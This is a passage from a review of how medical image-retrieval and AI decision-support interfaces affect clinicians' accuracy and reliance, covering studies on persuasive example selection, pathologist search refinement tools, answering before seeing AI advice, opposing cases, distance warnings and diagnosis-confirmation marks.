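penalty = max(0, distance to the X-ray judged more similar − distance to the other X-ray + 1)

The penalty disappears only when the X-ray that people judged less similar is at least 1 unit further away. Participants' accuracy depended heavily on both the embedding and the policy:

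| What the network learned from | Neutral | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses alone | 63.8% | 77.0% |
| Diagnoses and similarity judgments | 79.1% | 90.0% |

Accuracy was 65.9% with one randomly chosen X-ray from each class, so neutral support from the ordinary embedding was no better than random examples. Showing an alternative helped these participants only when the software's similarity measure resembled their own judgments of similarity.

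The persuasive policy scored higher because the AI was usually right. Participants who pick the X-ray that looks more like the patient's will usually pick the AI's prediction, since the software has deliberately chosen a poor match for the other class. The network trained on diagnoses alone classified 97.3% of the X-rays correctly. Suppose the AI behind the 90.0% figure was equally accurate, and participants followed its hidden prediction equally often whether it was right or wrong. If f is the share of answers that followed it, then:

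0.973 × f + 0.027 × (1 − f) = 0.90, which gives f = 0.92

On the X-rays that the AI got wrong, participants would then have been right only 8% of the time. With an AI that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would drop to about 67%. Accuracy under the neutral policy would probably drop too, because a worse AI tends to have a worse embedding, but that policy wouldn't hide the best match for the correct answer. Liu and colleagues used the persuasive policy only to evaluate embeddings and don't recommend it in practice. The persuasive policy amounts to AI advice, even though the screen shows no AI diagnosis.

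These results may not carry over to clinicians. The participants had little except resemblance to guide them, whereas a radiologist knows what pneumonia looks like and would probably gain less from the examples. Radiologists might also be harder to persuade. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of the public but hardly changed that of physicians, although the physicians' accuracy was already low and could not fall much. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations in the same experiment often made lay participants more confident whether or not the AI was right, while physicians' confidence came to match their accuracy more closely. Radiologists would also judge similarity differently, so an embedding trained on lay judgments may suit them badly.

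Most diagnoses involve more than two possibilities. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested a version for many classes on bird photographs. Sixty lay users saw photographs, each with the AI's predicted species and five examples, and accepted or rejected each prediction. When all five examples showed the predicted species, users were right 54.55% of the time, barely better than guessing. When each example came from a different one of the AI's five most probable species, users were right 64.58% of the time and accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions.

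This design can help only if the right answer is among the candidates. That was rarely a problem with the birds, because the right species was usually among those the AI rated most probable. But a patient may have a disease to which the AI assigns a very low probability or that the archive lacks. The clinician would then see five different diagnoses and might reasonably assume that they covered the possibilities.

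Ranking by distance alone has the opposite weakness, because common diseases can displace rare ones in the results. In *How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images* (Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins, 2018), 16 graduate students sorted skin growths into four categories, with and without the 15 most similar archived images. Accuracy rose from 51.6% without the images to 60.9% with them. For ordinary moles, correct answers rose from 50 to 72 out of 80, but for seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless scaly growths, they fell from 29 to 19, a change that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the archive held too few of these growths for many to appear in the results.

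Only four photographs appeared in both conditions, so some of these changes may reflect how hard the photographs were. The students' confidence also rose, from 3.47 to 3.70 out of 5. A thesis on the same interface, SadeghiSheikhTabaghi (2018), tested 34 people without medical training and also found gains in accuracy and confidence.

Reserving a place for every category would have guaranteed that the keratoses appeared. But many categories would crowd the display, and Tschandl and colleagues' raters opened few of the 28 images they were offered. Showing one image for each serious candidate is probably a better compromise, though no study described here has had clinicians use both that display and an ordinary ranked list to compare them.

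### Letting the user redefine similarity

A pathologist who sees irrelevant cases may want to tell the software which feature matters. Cai and colleagues built a prototype at Google, called SMILY, with three tools for this. The user can crop the image to search with one gland instead of the whole field, or pin useful results to find more like them. Sliders let the user ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer.

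To build the sliders, pathologists marked which of 100 images showed each feature. A simple classifier then found the direction in the embedding that best separated images with the feature from images without it. If q is the embedding of the patient's image and v is the direction for fused glands, moving the slider halfway gives:

new query = q + 0.5 × v

The software returns the neighbours of this new point. In a blind comparison, pathologists rated how strongly the wanted feature appeared in the results on a seven-point scale. The average rating rose from 2.6 to 5.4 with the sliders, from 2.8 to 5.3 with cropping and from 2.8 to 4.6 with pinned examples.

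Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary ranked list. They rated SMILY's results more useful for diagnosis (4.7 compared with 3.7 out of 7) and the tool itself more capable (6.0 compared with 4.7), and all twelve preferred it. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two interfaces (p = 0.55). With only 36 readings for each, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 30 percentage points or more. The researchers had also chosen images on which pathologists had previously disagreed, so it is harder to say what the correct grade was. The study is good evidence that pathologists like and trust these tools, but it doesn't show that the tools help them catch errors.

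Some pathologists used the tools to test the software. When a search returned surprising results, they wondered whether the software was wrong or they had missed something. They could crop out the feature they suspected of distorting the results and search again. If the surprising diagnosis disappeared, that feature had probably caused it. If it remained, they had a reason to reconsider their own view.

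Others felt reassured about their diagnosis when each round of refining the search brought up more similar images with that diagnosis. This reassurance can be circular, especially with pinned examples, because the software then searches with the average of the pinned images' embeddings, not the patient's image.

Suppose a pathologist suspects that a tumour is grade 3 when it is grade 4. The first page of search results shows eight grade 3 cases and seven grade 4 cases. To refine the search, the pathologist pins two grade 3 cases that look right, and the next page shows thirteen grade 3 cases and two grade 4 cases. The number of grade 3 cases rose only because the pathologist searched with grade 3 cases. Pinning two grade 4 cases might have produced a page dominated as heavily by grade 4. A fairer test would be to run both searches and compare the best matches from each with the patient's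 slide.

One participant worried that using the sliders meant "putting in my subjective interpretation hoping to get that response back". Cai and colleagues name confirmation bias as a risk, although they found no sign that it made decisions worse. They suggest that the software could point out refinements the user hasn't tried, or signal when a refinement has strengthened a diagnosis the user isn't considering. The pathologists did not test either feature.

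### Making the clinician think first

Another approach changes when the clinician sees the retrieved cases. A radiologist who writes down a diagnosis before opening the results can't anchor on those cases while forming it. Researchers have mostly tested this with AI advice rather than retrieved cases.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used a task that anyone can do. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing, because they interrupt quick, automatic agreement.

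When the AI was wrong, participants identified the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, 27% with forcing, and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so asking for a first answer was not clearly better than imposing a delay.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that accuracy on the correct suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing made participants more cautious about both good and bad advice. They also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust a design less when it protected them better from wrong suggestions.

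Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the order of reading with specialists, though their patients were dogs. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings, and an AI flagged the findings it considered present. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could then revise them. The table gives their accuracy on findings that radiologists usually agree about:

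| | Flags from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Much as in the meal experiment, answering first seemed to help the radiologists slightly when the AI was wrong and hurt them slightly when it was right. The difference for wrong advice could easily be chance. If both measured differences are accurate, the AI would have to be wrong on more than a third of these findings for answering first to help overall.

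Those who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were (94% compared with 90%). They seem to have replaced one anchoring bias with another, now staying too close to their own first answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

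Clinicians might resist retrieved cases less than a flag, because the cases give them something to compare. But a radiologist who has already recorded a diagnosis may still dismiss a retrieved case that contradicts it. Even then, hospitals can use the recorded diagnosis to count harmful changes to it.

### Showing cases instead of a verdict

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, tested case retrieval with ten orthopaedic spine specialists and six residents, who each looked for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays. After they recorded a first diagnosis for each X-ray, the software showed them three similar cases with known diagnoses, but gave no diagnosis of its own. Two of the cases had the diagnosis the clinician had just given, and the third was the most similar case with the opposite diagnosis.

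| First answer | Final answer | Number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |
| Right | Right | 222 |

After clinicians saw the opposing case, their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not statistically significant. The reported test treats the first and final answers as if they came from different people, but McNemar's test on the 16 changed answers gives a p-value of about 0.21, so the difference is still not significant. Clinicians changed about 2% of their correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 18% of their mistakes, leaving 50 of 61 uncorrected.

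The layout may partly explain this. The software chose two cases that matched the clinician's answer and one that opposed it, so the labels always favoured that answer by two to one, even when it was wrong. A clinician who wrongly saw a fracture, for example, got two cases with fractures and one without. The labels are therefore no evidence of which answer is right, but anyone who counts them will feel that their answer is supported. When confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. Showing one case for each answer, as Liu and colleagues did, would at least remove the built-in majority.

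Even the most similar cases could mislead. One X-ray showed a fracture that is hard to see on plain film, but its closest matches had no fracture. Cabitza and colleagues point out that this could lead a clinician to miss the injury. They add that a clinician could order an unnecessary scan for another X-ray, which showed no fracture but whose closest match had one. They don't report how the readers' answers changed on these two X-rays.

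Specialists seem to have benefited more from the similar cases than residents did. Judging from the published rates, specialists corrected ten mistakes and changed two correct answers to wrong ones, while residents corrected one mistake and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. However, the residents started with higher accuracy, and the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. Residents still rated the similar cases as more useful than specialists did, so clinicians' opinions of a feature may not show who benefits from it.

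*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a later experiment. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists recorded a diagnosis for each of 18 difficult X-rays, then saw two heat maps, one supporting each possible answer. Experienced readers improved on complex cases (p = 0.045), but less experienced readers benefited less. The researchers suspect that weighing two opposing explanations is too demanding for less experienced readers. If so, opposing cases may be least useful to clinicians still in training, who are often expected to benefit most from retrieval.

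Opposing suggestions can also leave clinicians unable to decide. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports comments from physicians who received AI advice while treating simulated patients. Some saw one recommended treatment, and others saw several options.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, six physicians found divergent suggestions confusing or uncomfortable, including one who was frustrated by "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Five of the six had seen several options. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. These comments come from only a few of the 158 respondents, but they suggest that clinicians may need help resolving a conflict as well as noticing it.

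Contrasting information may improve clinicians' own judgment over time. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment with 628 people that contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to decide without help more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing accuracy. A clinician who learns how two diseases differ could use that knowledge on later patients, even when the software retrieves poor matches.

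### Distances and warnings

A ranked list shows which case is nearest but not how near it is. Displaying the distance could stop a clinician from anchoring on a poor match. A distance of 4.2 means nothing by itself, so the software would have to compare it with other distances, such as those between each archived case and its own nearest neighbour. If 98% of those are below 4.2, the new case is unusually far from anything in the archive, and the software could warn the clinician that there is no close match.

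A warning that the archive may lack a patient's disease is less useful if it often appears for other patients too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease that the archive lacks, and the warning appears for 6 of them and for 5% of the other 990, or about 50 patients. Only about one warning in nine would be justified, and clinicians might learn to ignore them. For the other four patients with a missing disease, a clinician might take the absence of a warning as a sign that the archive covers their disease.

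A short distance between two scans can also falsely reassure clinicians if the scans are close only because they came from the same machine, or if the network has placed the patient's scan among cases of the wrong disease.

SMILY included a chart of each result's distance from the query, coloured by diagnosis. The twelve pathologists used it together with the other tools, so the study can't show what the distances contributed. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) provides some indirect evidence from a general image classifier. People were better at predicting whether the classifier would label an image correctly when they had information about the image's nearest neighbours, and the improvement seemed to depend on how similar those neighbours were. But the neighbours may also have changed how participants classified the image themselves, so information that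 helps someone predict an AI's mistake could also lead them to make the same mistake.

Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) wanted to know how reliable the predictions and explanations were. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) proposes that medical AI supply reliability information and relevant reference cases instead of explaining its verdicts. Cabitza and colleagues also describe systems that give no advice on cases too unlike their training data, but did not include this feature in their experiment. None of the experiments described here tested a warning that the archive holds no close match.

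### Marking how each diagnosis was confirmed

Spada and colleagues want archives to hold cases with strong proof of diagnosis. Where the proof varies, the software could mark each neighbour as confirmed by biopsy, by follow-up or only by a radiologist's report. In the earlier example with two diseases, a neighbour with a certain label multiplied the odds by 4, and one from an archive with 25% wrong labels multiplied them by about 1.9. Suppose two neighbours have biopsy-proven disease A and three have disease B according to reports of that poorer quality. If the neighbours are independent, the odds are:

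odds for A = (4 × 4) ÷ (1.86 × 1.86 × 1.86) ≈ 2.5 to 1

Most of the labels say B, but the evidence favours A. Without the marks, a clinician would have no way of knowing this.

The marks could mislead too. A biopsy proves what the archived patient had, not that the new patient has the same disease, and a clinician may give a poor visual match too much weight because its diagnosis is certain. Marking the source of information also doesn't guarantee that clinicians will use it critically. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions with help from a language model that cited source passages. They did not know in advance that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate but also led to false reliance. Cited passages are only roughly analogous to archived diagnoses, and this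 report only proposes that marks beside retrieved images would help.

### Prompting a second source

Software that records the clinician's diagnosis could suggest consulting another source when the diagnoses of the retrieved cases differ from it. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output might have benefited from such a prompt, because they were less inclined to seek a second opinion when their answer differed from the AI's. However, the experiment recorded only whether they wanted a second opinion and did not test a prompt.

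Prompting clinicians whenever a neighbour has a different diagnosis from theirs would be tiresome, because even clinicians who are right often see such a neighbour. In the earlier example with two diseases and five independent neighbours, software that prompted only when at least three neighbours had a different diagnosis would prompt 6% of clinicians who were right and 94% of those who were wrong. If the five neighbours counted as one, these figures would be 20% and 80%.

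The second source also has to provide different evidence, because a colleague who sees the first diagnosis and the same five neighbours may repeat the mistake. Clinicians are more likely to find the mistake if a colleague reads the scan without that information, or if they use a test that measures something the scan can't show.
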